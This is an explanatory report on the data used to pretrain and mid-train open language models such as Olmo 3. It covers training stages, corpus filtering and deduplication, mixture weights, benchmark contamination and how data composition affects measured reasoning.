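# Open pretraining and mid-training data for language models, and how its composition shapes reasoning

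## Training stages, data mixtures and how reasoning is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token a little more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue a proof or a computer program about as fluently as a news story. How well it does each depends heavily on the training text, which most developers keep secret.

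The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, is one of a few groups that publish their training data. It released its Olmo 3 models with their data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each training stage in detail, and the stages follow an order that most developers now use.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, used about 5.9 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 5.5 trillion for the larger, mostly from web pages, with some academic papers, code and mathematics. Mid-training continued next-token prediction on 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining budget, from a selected mixture rich in mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and written-out reasoning. In the third stage, long-context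 extension, Ai2 trained the model on another 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the larger model) so that it could process 65,536 tokens at once instead of 8,192. About a third of that text came from long documents and the rest from the mid-training mixture, which kept the model from getting worse at shorter tasks. These three stages produce a base model, which continues text but has not yet been tuned to behave as an assistant.

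Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For a reasoning model, these include thinking traces, which are long chains of working usually written by another model. Ai2 then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this last stage, the model generates its own attempts at a problem, a program checks whether each answer is right, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The method suits problems with checkable answers, above all mathematics and code, although Ai2 also extended it to general chat.

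Mid-training has a large effect for its size. On Ai2's own test suite, the 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 after pretraining to 59.8 after mid-training, and its code score rose from 19.8 to 31.9. Its score on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology rose much less, from 71.9 to 78.2. Some of the gain in mathematics probably comes from training on problems that resemble the tests, since Ai2 generated part of the new data from a benchmark's training examples.

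The term "mid-training" has no settled meaning. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes long-context extension in it, while Ai2 counts that separately. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) requires that the specialised data stay mixed with general text, and calls the stage continued pretraining if the general share falls to zero. In its experiments on models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, mixtures led to better results on the target subject than purely specialised data and caused less forgetting of general training. The benefits were narrow. Adding code or mathematics helped with that subject, while mixtures of instructions or general knowledge changed almost nothing.

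### Pools, mixes and weights

Developers sample a training mix from a larger pool of text that they have gathered and cleaned. Ai2's pretraining pool holds 9.3 trillion tokens and its mix 5.9 trillion. The mixture weight of a source or topic is its share of the mix, and setting the weights often means repeating some text and cutting other text. FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, has 34 billion tokens in the pool and 152 billion in the mix, so each page appears about four and a half times on average. Ai2 cut web text as a whole from 8.1 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. Repetition has diminishing returns, and Ai2 limited each web document to seven passes.

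Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, distinguish choosing which documents to keep (selection) from choosing how much to draw from each domain (mixing). They define an example as high-quality if using training budget on it improves the chosen objective from the model's current state. By that definition, a well-argued essay on ethics is poor data for a developer whose objective is a mathematics score.

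Some of the text is synthetic, meaning a model wrote or rewrote it. For example, a developer might ask a model to turn a messy web page into a clean worked solution, or to write a hundred variants of a known problem. Olmo 3's pretraining mix consists of natural text, while Ai2 labels more than half of the mid-training tokens as synthetic.

### Why late data counts for more

Ai2 keeps its small, valuable sources for mid-training partly because they would make up a tiny share of the data if mixed with trillions of other tokens. The timing of data within training also has its own effect, because of how training changes the parameters.

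Each update moves the parameters by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Developers usually raise this rate quickly at the start and lower it later. Annealing means lowering it towards zero at the end of a stage, often while switching to better data. The model learns more from each batch of text when the rate is high, but its parameters stay noisy, and lowering the rate lets them settle.

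Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured what a finished model retains. They ran it again over its own training batches, in the original order, and recorded the loss on each (loss is a measure of prediction error). On early batches the model did about as well as on text it had never met, because thousands of later updates had worn away what it learned from them. With AdamW, the standard training algorithm, the final parameters are a weighted sum of all the updates, and the weight on the update at step *i* is

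*c*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ*λ* × (1 − *η*ᵢ₊₁*λ*) × (1 − *η*ᵢ₊₂*λ*) × … × (1 − *η*_T*λ*)

where *η*ᵢ is the learning rate at step *i*, *λ* is a small constant called weight decay, and *T* is the last step. Every later step multiplies the contribution by a number slightly below one, so early updates fade. The factor *η*ᵢ at the front works against the very last updates, since by then the learning rate may be tiny. The best place for valuable data is therefore late, but often not last.

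Bergsma and his co-authors tested this on models of 610 million parameters. Each model trained on 50 billion tokens, including a block of 5 billion that was rich in code. For each learning-rate schedule, they trained ten models, each with the block in a different tenth of the run. Only the block's position changed, so the comparison separates the effect of timing from that of content. The models predicted code best when the block was at the position indicated by the retention curve. In a schedule that cut the learning rate by a factor of 100 after 70% of training, the best position was before the cut.

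Later work confirms that the data schedule and the learning rate schedule interact. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) pretrained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then continued for 21 billion more with a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, the model predicted mathematics better if the mathematical text came earlier, mixed with web text. When the rate stayed constant, saving all the mathematical text for the end worked best. Loss was lowest when the rate stayed high after the mathematics was introduced and fell only over the last 10 to 40% of the period that contained it. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that more curated data in the final tenth of training raised benchmark scores when the learning rate held steady and then dropped, but slightly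 lowered them when the rate declined gradually throughout. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated text becomes harmful sooner when the learning rate declines early.

So it is a good rule of thumb that data seen late in training has more influence, but it holds only conditionally. There is also some evidence against adding data too late. Liu and colleagues found that when code was added late in training, increasing its share could not make up for the delay. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than Olmo 3 and measured loss, which is not quite the same as reasoning.

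### How reasoning is measured

For reasoning itself, researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. Seven recur throughout the literature.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps |
| MATH | Problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions |
| AIME | A harder US competition paper, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999 |
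| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions from a description; the code has to pass tests |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, with new ones added over time so that some postdate a model's training |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, among them law, history, philosophy and physics |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |

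All of these benchmarks except MMLU are technical. MMLU includes moral and legal questions, but it scores only the chosen letter, not the argument behind it. Data could therefore make a model better at weighing a hard ethical case without changing any score in the table. Developers who choose their mix by such scores will tend to drop that data. Ettinger and colleagues say they prioritized science, medicine, mathematics and code when choosing their development benchmarks.

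A benchmark also tells developers little when a model is too weak for it. Small models score at or near chance on most of these tests, and small models are the ones on which developers can afford to try out data. Ai2 gets around this with bits per byte. Instead of asking the model for an answer, researchers take a correct answer and calculate how improbable the model finds it:

bits per byte = −log₂ *p*(answer | question) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

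If a model gives a 40-byte answer a probability of about one in a million (2⁻²⁰), the result is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5 bits per byte. Lower is better, and the number falls smoothly as a model improves, even long before the model can solve anything unaided. But the measure rewards familiarity with the wording of one particular answer, and a model may give a correct solution a relatively high probability without being able to produce it.

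For models that can produce solutions, the common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing *n* attempts, counting the *c* correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. The gap between the two matters for reinforcement learning. A rise in pass@1 alone may mean only that the model now gives reliably an answer it could already reach on occasion, whereas a rise at large *k* suggests that it can solve problems it could not solve before.

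Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data, can make any of these scores unreliable. Ai2 searched its mid-training data for word sequences that matched its benchmarks and found complete test or validation sets, many of them inside well-known public datasets. It then ran mid-training with and without the contaminated documents. Scores on some benchmarks, including a reading test called DROP and a version of MATH, were noticeably lower after the cleaning. Part of that drop may come from losing legitimate practice material, because Ai2 also removed the benchmarks' training examples. The GSM8K score rose after the cleaning, even though that benchmark had leaked in full, perhaps because the leaked copies had a different format from the test. Contamination is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but its presence doesn't show whether the score is too high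 or too low, or by how much.

### Open data and open weights

Ai2 could run that check because it had the training data, and outsiders can repeat it because Ai2 published the data. Outsiders cannot run the same check on most "open" models. An open-weight release contains the finished parameters, which anyone can download, run and modify. A fully open release adds the training data and code, and Olmo 3's also includes the training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The European Open Source AI Index grades data, weights, code and documentation separately, and places Meta's Llama, which offers little beyond weights, near the opposite end from Olmo. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra falls between the two, since most but not all of its data is public, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models.

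This difference has already confused research on reasoning. Many studies of reinforcement learning start from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In some of them, rewards unrelated to correctness raised mathematics scores about as much as rewards for correct answers did. Ettinger and colleagues point to contamination as a possible cause, since a model that has already seen the problems may need little further training to recall the answers. Nobody outside Alibaba can check this, because the training data is secret. Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers can search it for the problems, or remove them and train the model again.

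Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors, which few university groups could afford to repeat. But mid-training took only a day and a half of that time, and outsiders can start from the published checkpoint at the end of pretraining and change only the later stages. Ai2 also released smaller sample mixes of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training.

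### What different kinds of study can establish

An inventory of an open corpus shows what went into a model but not how it affected the model. To measure effects, some researchers train many small proxy models on different mixtures and look for the weights that go with the lowest bits per byte, though someone still has to confirm that the ranking holds for a model hundreds of times larger. Ablations repeat a training run with one ingredient changed or removed, which gives good causal evidence about that ingredient at that point in training. A microanneal applies the same idea with less compute. Ai2 typically takes 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset, adds 5 billion tokens of web text, trains briefly, and compares the result with a run on web text alone. Other groups mid-train an existing model and then apply reinforcement learning to find out whether the added data changes what the later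 stage can achieve. If the original model's data is secret, they cannot tell how much of the skill the model already had. Training from scratch on fully controlled data removes that doubt, but the models are small and the problems often artificial. Tracing methods take a finished answer and estimate which training documents contributed to it. Conduct is also harder to study, because a program can seldom check whether a model behaved well.

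## What the open pretraining corpora contain

Most open pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2007 and lets anyone download them. The archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. The raw archive is poor training material because it is full of menus, spam and duplicate pages. To build a corpus, developers extract the readable text, discard most of it, and add material the crawl covers badly, such as source code and scientific papers. Each of these decisions changes the balance of subjects, often before developers have set any mixture weights.

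### From C4 to Nemotron-CC

Google built C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) in 2019 by applying a few rules to a single month's web crawl, which left about 156 billion tokens. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes the rules. Google dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. It also dropped every page with a curly bracket, because these are common in code and rare in prose, so C4 contains very little code. The obscenity filter also removed a disproportionate share of text by and about minorities.

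In the same year, *CCNet* (2019) introduced a learned filter. It scores each page with a small language model trained on Wikipedia and keeps the pages that the model predicts well, on the assumption that good text resembles an encyclopaedia.

In 2020, EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community of volunteers, built the Pile by combining filtered web pages with 21 other sources, including arXiv papers, GitHub code, medical articles, court opinions and books. It totalled 825 gibibytes, or roughly 300 billion tokens. Later mixes also combine web text with specialised collections. RedPajama (2023), from the company Together AI, had 1.2 trillion tokens and reproduced the recipe Meta had described for its first Llama model, giving outsiders an open copy of a mix already known to work.

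Ai2's *Dolma* (2024) contains 3 trillion tokens, and Ai2 published the reasons for its choices and its filtering experiments along with the text. Ai2 filtered with rules and deliberately avoided learned quality filters. It was surprised to find that the rules left the proportions of pages that resemble Wikipedia and pages that don't unchanged, so rules and learned filters apparently detect different faults.

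Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, built FineWeb in 2024 from 96 web crawls. Basic filtering left about 36 trillion tokens, and deduplication and further filters reduced this to 15 trillion. Hugging Face used a new method to choose the filters. It trained small models on different versions of the text and kept the filters that raised benchmark scores. It defines low-quality data as data that lowers a model's performance.

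Two other corpora released in 2024 brought learned filters back. FineWeb-Edu keeps the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational. DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) provides a fixed pool of 240 trillion tokens so that teams can compare filters on the same data, and its own best filter kept about 4 trillion. Both filters raised benchmark scores considerably but discarded about 90% of the data. Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *Nemotron-CC* that this is too much for a developer who wants to train on 15 trillion tokens. They combined several classifiers, relied less on rule-based filters, and had a model rephrase web pages. The resulting corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic.

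According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 15 trillion tokens using Nemotron-CC beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU. The benefit varied widely and averaged only half a point across ten tasks.

Together, these changes in data have mattered more than changes in the models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public corpora from each year between 2019 and 2025 and public training recipes from the same period. Better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, while better architectures and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han measured these gains on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Corpus builders have used similar tests to choose their filters, so abilities that no benchmark covered may have improved much less.

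### Collections of mathematics and code

Ordinary text extraction loses equations, because web pages often store them as images or scripts that the extractor drops. OpenWebMath (2023) used an extractor that preserves equations to collect 14.7 billion tokens of mathematical pages from Common Crawl. Proof-Pile-2, released the same year, combined OpenWebMath with scientific papers and mathematical code, for a total of 55 billion tokens. Ai2 still takes its arXiv papers from Proof-Pile-2 because they retain LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas.

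For mathematical web pages, Ai2 has since replaced OpenWebMath with FineMath, which Hugging Face built by applying an educational classifier to mathematical text. Ai2 kept the pages that scored at least 3. MegaMath (2025) is much larger, at 371 billion tokens, and includes code and synthetic text. Nemotron-CC-Math (2025) has 133 billion tokens from pages that NVIDIA first rendered in a text browser to preserve equations regardless of the page's format.

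Most open code comes from The Stack v2 (2024), which covers more than 600 programming languages and draws on Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. Its training version has about 900 billion tokens. Stack-Edu is a subset of about 137 billion tokens from it, selected by language-specific classifiers that rate how well a file would teach programming.

Other subjects have received less of this work. One exception is the Pile of Law (2022), a 256-gigabyte collection of legal and administrative text, but Dolma 3 has no dedicated source of that kind.

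### How quality filters change the subject matter

To build FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 70B score several hundred thousand web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in school teaching. Hugging Face then trained a much smaller classifier to predict those scores, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher.

A filter that selects for explanatory writing should raise the share of science in a corpus, even though it wasn't designed to, because explanation is common on science pages and rarer in fiction, sport, product reviews and personal blogs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 pages are about science, and that the classifier accepts 40% of those but only 8% of the rest. It then keeps 20 science pages and 76 others, so science rises from 5% of the corpus to 21% before any developer reweights the data.

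Explanations of history or philosophy can also pass such a filter. The filter is more likely to remove text in which people argue, give advice or settle a dispute without trying to teach, and that text may matter more for practical judgement.

Developers accept the loss because the filters work well on their benchmarks. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on classifier-selected text matched the baseline's MMLU score with as little as 15% of the training tokens. Some gains of this kind may be illusory, because Godey and colleagues, who studied English and French data, found that learned quality filters amplify benchmark contamination. The filters favor pages that look educational, such as exam questions with worked answers, and some of those pages may be copied from the benchmark itself.

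Rule-based filters have the opposite effect because they were designed for ordinary prose. A page of equations or program code tends to have odd punctuation, short lines and many symbols. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the standard rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in the model's web collections for science, code and mathematics, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. That is 13% of all the unique text in the mix. Beam's developers instead wrote separate rules for each field, repeatedly adjusting the filters and reviewing what they removed. Part of the recent growth in technical data therefore comes from changing filters that used to remove it.

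### Dolma 3 step by step

To build Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, Ai2 started from 104 crawls up to the end of 2024, which contained 252.6 billion web documents. It removed spam and adult sites by their addresses, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and then pages that were not in English. These filters removed 84.6% of the documents, leaving 38.8 billion.

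Ai2 then removed duplicates in three rounds. The first deleted exact copies, which made up 67% of the documents and reduced the total to 12.8 billion. The second dealt with near-copies, such as the same article under different page headers. A standard measure of how similar two documents are is the Jaccard similarity:

*J*(A, B) = number of distinct word sequences found in both ÷ number found in either

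Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long. MinHash instead converts every word sequence in a document into a number and stores only the smallest. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals *J*. Repeating this with many different conversions gives each document a short list of numbers, which a program can use to find likely near-copies. Ai2 compared these candidates in full and kept the most recent version of each, which left 9.8 billion documents.

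The third round worked inside documents, removing repeated passages of 500 bytes or more but keeping at least one copy of each. This cut the text by another 14% and left about 9.7 billion documents. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that frequent copying is a weak sign that a page is good. Deduplication therefore discards some useful information, but Ai2 preferred to start without duplicates and choose later which documents to repeat.

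Next, Ai2 used one classifier to assign every document to one of 24 topics, such as politics or software development, and another to score its quality. Ai2 then divided each topic into 20 equal bands by quality score, which gives 480 buckets.

The quality classifier learned to distinguish ordinary web text from four collections of good examples. One was ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other three, OpenHermes, UltraChat and WildChat, consist of instructions and conversations with chatbots. The classifier therefore gives high scores to pages that resemble helpful answers. A diary or a parliamentary speech will probably score lower, however good it is.

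Ai2 shifted the mix from politics to science through its topic weights, which strongly favour science, mathematics, technology and software. The classifier could not have caused this shift by itself, because Ai2 ranked each page only against others on the same topic. Ai2 chose the weights with the help of small proxy models, using DCLM's already filtered text because its own web pool was unfinished, and assumed that they would also work for that pool.

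Within each topic, Ai2 repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In one example, the top 5% appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. The final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, at most one for every 80 in the crawls. These documents average about 1,400 tokens, compared with 840 in the pool.

Academic PDFs went through a separate process. Ai2 crawled 238 million of them, starting from academic sites and paper repositories, and respected site owners' crawling instructions and paywalls. It converted them to text with its own tool, olmOCR, which left 160 million English documents. Removing duplicates left 156 million, and removing documents with sensitive personal information left 148 million. The second step depended on the kind of document, since an author's name and employer belong on a conference paper but are private on a bank statement. Final filters, which also dropped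 documents made up mostly of tables or numbers, left 108 million.

| Source | Pool, tokens | Share of pool | Final mix, tokens | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code (Stack-Edu) | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages (FineMath) | 34.1 billion | 0.4% | 152 billion | 2.6% |
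| arXiv papers with LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 0.2% | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 0.04% | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 100% | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

Besides repeating the mathematical pages, Ai2 repeated its code about three times and its arXiv papers more than twice, and it reduced every other source. Code, FineMath and arXiv together make up about 2% of the pool but over 10% of the mix. The technical share of the mix is higher than that, because the web portion also leans towards science and software, and some of the PDFs are scientific papers.

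Dolma 3's pretraining mix has no source dedicated to ethics, law or history. Text on these subjects can still reach the model through web pages and PDFs, both of which cover all 24 topics. The original Dolma included out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg and discussions from Reddit, but neither is a pretraining source in Dolma 3.

### Corpora with cleared rights

Common Crawl archives web pages without checking who owns them, and the open licence on a corpus such as FineWeb covers the compilation but not the pages in it. Some groups avoid this problem by using only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have licensed for reuse.

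The largest English-language effort is the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text that EleutherAI and its partners spent two years assembling. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the successor to the Pile. The Common Pile's 30 sources include arXiv and medical papers, US patents, court rulings, British parliamentary debates and Project Gutenberg's books, according to the technology news site The Decoder. To test the collection, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. The models were competitive with Meta's first two generations of Llama at similar compute. They did well on code and academic knowledge, but worse on some tests of everyday common sense.

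Programmers and scientists often publish under open licences, while bloggers, journalists and people in discussion forums mostly don't. Restricting a corpus to cleared text therefore removes relatively little code and science, but much more ordinary writing about daily life. Legal and political argument is better represented than in most web corpora, because court rulings and parliamentary debates are public records.

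*Common Corpus* (Langlais, 2026) describes a multilingual collection of about 2 trillion tokens with documented provenance. It contains a large amount of code, as well as government documents, cultural works, scientific texts and web pages. Two small models trained on it performed about as well as others of their size, but small models are a weak test of harder reasoning.

The Institutional Books corpus contains 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, totaling 242 billion tokens (Zittrain, 2025, *Institutional Books 1.0*). The volumes come from a wider collection that covers more than 250 languages. Because most public-domain books are old, the corpus adds almost no code and little modern mathematics, but it contains long-form argument and narrative on a scale that few other open sources offer.

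MixtureVitae (2025) comes closest to removing the penalty on technical subjects. Nguyen and colleagues combined permissively licensed and public-domain text, some low-risk additions such as government works, and synthetic instruction and reasoning data. In matched experiments with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, it outperformed other permissively licensed corpora. The largest model, trained on 300 billion tokens, beat one trained on FineWeb-Edu and came close to one trained on DCLM. The synthetic reasoning data probably explains much of its strength in mathematics and code, so the comparison does not show how well the licensed text would do alone.

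Licences also affect the filters. The developers of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model, wanted to use FineWeb-Edu but objected to Llama's licence restrictions, because Llama had supplied the scores for the dataset's classifier. They repeated the whole procedure with the open-weight Qwen3-32B as the judge (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026).

### Open corpora at the end of 2026

Newer projects mostly combine the corpora described above. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) documents the data of Marin, an open model project at the research organisation Open Athena. Marin's registry lists 152 open datasets totalling 25.25 trillion tokens. A few large datasets from Ai2, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and an EU-funded language technology project supply most of the text. The rest comes from many small collections, which include mathematics problems, books from Institutional Books, and records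 of software agents at work.

Many open datasets overlap heavily because they derive from the same crawls. Marin's deduplication removed 2.13 trillion tokens, about 8% of the total. A further search for 13-word sequences shared with benchmarks removed 13.66 billion tokens. Neither step would reliably catch a page that a model has paraphrased, and the large suppliers now publish much paraphrased text. Marin then sorted the remaining documents into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands, and used over 1,000 small training runs to set the buckets' weights. It calibrated the quality bands separately for prose, code and mathematics so that code is not judged by the standards of prose.

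The result of this work went into Marin's largest model, which has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. In early September, Hall announced in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that the run had begun a couple of weeks earlier and was planned to cover 18 trillion tokens over about three months. Dial reported in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) that Marin completed pretraining on November 5. The team changed the data mix during the run, so the starting mix does not fully describe what the model was trained on.

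*Prelude 9B* introduces a 9-billion-parameter base model from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium co-funded by the European Union. The model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, but English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the mix. Much of the data comes from collections familiar from American projects, including DCLM, Nemotron-CC, MegaMath, FineMath and an earlier Olmo mix. OpenEuroLLM released the main training data at launch, but was still preparing the data for the final annealing phase. That gap is important because data used late in training tends to have more influence.

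NVIDIA keeps releasing new versions of Nemotron-CC, and Marin's developers name version 2.1 as an example of the data open models now rely on. Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 from scratch. Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining the larger model took nine and a half days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024. In June 2026, outsiders publicly questioned whether Ai2 still pretrained newer Olmo models from scratch. The Olmo 3 report dates from 2025, so it can't answer that question.

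Some developers have started to alter web text in ways that go beyond paraphrase. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers added one to five questions to the end of each high-quality page longer than 300 words. A typical question is which words appear exactly three times in the document. A program computes the answers, so the exercises cost almost nothing to produce and are seldom wrong. Relying on a program also limits the exercises to tasks such as counting words and spotting names, since no simple program can determine whether the page's argument is sound.

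The biggest change in method is in the filters, but AICC, a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens, had already replaced the usual rule-based extraction of text from web pages with a model. To isolate the effect of extraction, *AICC* (2025) applied the same filters to text extracted by rules and by the model. It reports that the model-extracted text produced better language models.

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both extraction and filtering with a language model. The model receives a web page's raw code and a written description of useful training data, and it either writes out clean text or discards the page. From the same crawl data, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models with 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters trained on the resulting text achieved up to 12.9% fewer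 bits per byte than models trained on DCLM or Nemotron-CC.

Running a large model over the whole web would be very expensive, so the project trained three small models to imitate the large model's decisions. Used in sequence, these imitators agreed with it on 94.6% of pages. For the models with 1 and 2.9 billion parameters, text that the imitators selected reduced bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1%. The project used the imitators to produce Atlantic-CC, an open corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, more than twice the size of the original Nemotron-CC.

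These results concern prediction by small models, and it is not yet clear how much they help with difficult reasoning. The definition of good data is now written in ordinary language, which may matter more for other uses. A group that wanted more careful ethical argument, or more examples of practical advice, could describe that instead and run the same procedure, though it would still need a way to test whether the resulting model was better.

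### What developers disclose about their data

Meta said it trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, but when NVIDIA released Nemotron-CC, it noted that little was known about the composition of those tokens. Large companies also seem to have moved from Common Crawl to their own crawlers, as Hall noted in *There is no posttraining data commons* (2026). This makes it harder to infer their data from public corpora.

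Other developers publish numbers without releasing enough material for outsiders to check them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives token counts for each web domain and shows how filtering changed them. But Beam's web text comes partly from third-party providers, and a proprietary program extracted it, so outsiders cannot repeat the process.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score major developers out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were especially secretive about a few subjects, including training data. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template covers the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains. Readers could learn from such a summary that a developer used a particular programming forum,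 but not whether the forum supplied 0.1% or 5% of the training tokens.

Even the most open projects cannot guarantee an exact copy of their training data. Ai2's released mixes are reconstructions of what it sampled during training. Marin publishes its registry and code but leaves the datasets with their creators, so data that a creator withdraws is no longer available through Marin either. One of its sources, version 3 of The Stack, is regularly updated to remove the work of programmers who opt out. Held acknowledges that this makes the full corpus impossible to reproduce exactly, and accepts that in order to leave creators in control of their work.

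## What goes into open mid-training mixtures

The mix of training text changes abruptly when pretraining ends. For Olmo 3, web pages drop from 76% of the tokens to 27%, the share of code almost triples, and synthetic text rises from zero to about 57%. Ai2 had already tried a narrower version of this change on OLMo 2, its previous generation of models.

### OLMo 2 and its weak mathematics

OLMo 2's pretraining mix had 3.9 trillion tokens, more than 95% of them from the web, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on the models. About 2% were code, and 0.6% were mathematical pages and proofs. After pretraining, the models were poor at grade-school math word problems. Ai2 built its mid-training mix, Dolmino Mix 1124, partly to correct this.

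About half of Dolmino Mix 1124 was still web text, though Ai2 filtered it more strictly than before. The rest came from academic papers, Wikipedia, questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, mathematics, and FLAN, a collection of language tasks written as instructions. Mathematics made up 21% of the 50-billion-token version, which Ai2 used for its 7-billion-parameter model. In the 300-billion-token version for larger models, the share was only 11% even with repetition, because Ai2 had just 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics. The only dedicated source of code was a set of 1.8 million tokens inside the mathematics collection.

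Nearly all of the mathematics was synthetic, and some of it was very simple. Ai2 included millions of tokens of bare arithmetic, such as "77 * 14 = 1078", and found that this reduced arithmetic mistakes in longer solutions. It also took training problems from GSM8K and replaced every number in the questions and answers, hoping that the model would learn the structure of the calculation and ignore the story around it. For more variety, it gave OpenAI's GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary people, such as a researcher who studies neural networks, and asked for a mathematics problem to suit each.

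### The Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix

For Olmo 3, Ai2 extended this approach beyond mathematics to code, question answering, instructions and thinking traces. It collected a pool of 2.19 trillion tokens and sampled 100 billion from it. The shares below are sums of the individual sources that Ettinger and colleagues list.

| Type of text | Share of mid-training mix | Share of pretraining mix | Main mid-training sources |
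|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.2%, almost all synthetic | 2.6%, natural web pages | OLMo 2's mathematics collection, CraneMath, MegaMatt, TinyMATH |
| Code | 20.0%, half synthetic | 6.9%, natural | Stack-Edu, CraneCode |
| Questions and answers | 13.9%, synthetic | No dedicated source | Rewritten Reddit threads, Wikipedia passages and web pages |
| Thinking traces | 8.3%, synthetic | No dedicated source | Nine collections, mostly mathematics and code |
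| Instructions | 6.1%, labelled synthetic | No dedicated source | FLAN, Ai2's Tülu 3 |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0% | 13.6% | The best of the pretraining PDFs |
| Web pages | 27.4% | 76.1% | Top tenth of the pretraining web text, and a new crawl of scientific and educational sites |
| arXiv, Wikipedia and Wikibooks | No dedicated source | 0.9% | None |

The model trains on far more code in pretraining (409 billion tokens) than in mid-training (20 billion). Mid-training still matters because it comes late and because its text has a different form. A mathematical web page may explain a theorem without using it, whereas most of the synthetic mathematics consists of problems with worked solutions.

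Ai2 deliberately kept question-answer and chat data out of pretraining. Such data has an outsized effect on benchmark scores, so it could hide the effects of other sources in an ablation.

The ordinary web text in mid-training leans less towards science than it did in pretraining. Ai2 had reweighted web topics strongly towards science and software during pretraining. For mid-training, it took the best pages of every topic in their natural proportions, because the reweighting brought no further benefit in its tests. The new crawl, at 5% of the mix, offsets some of this shift.

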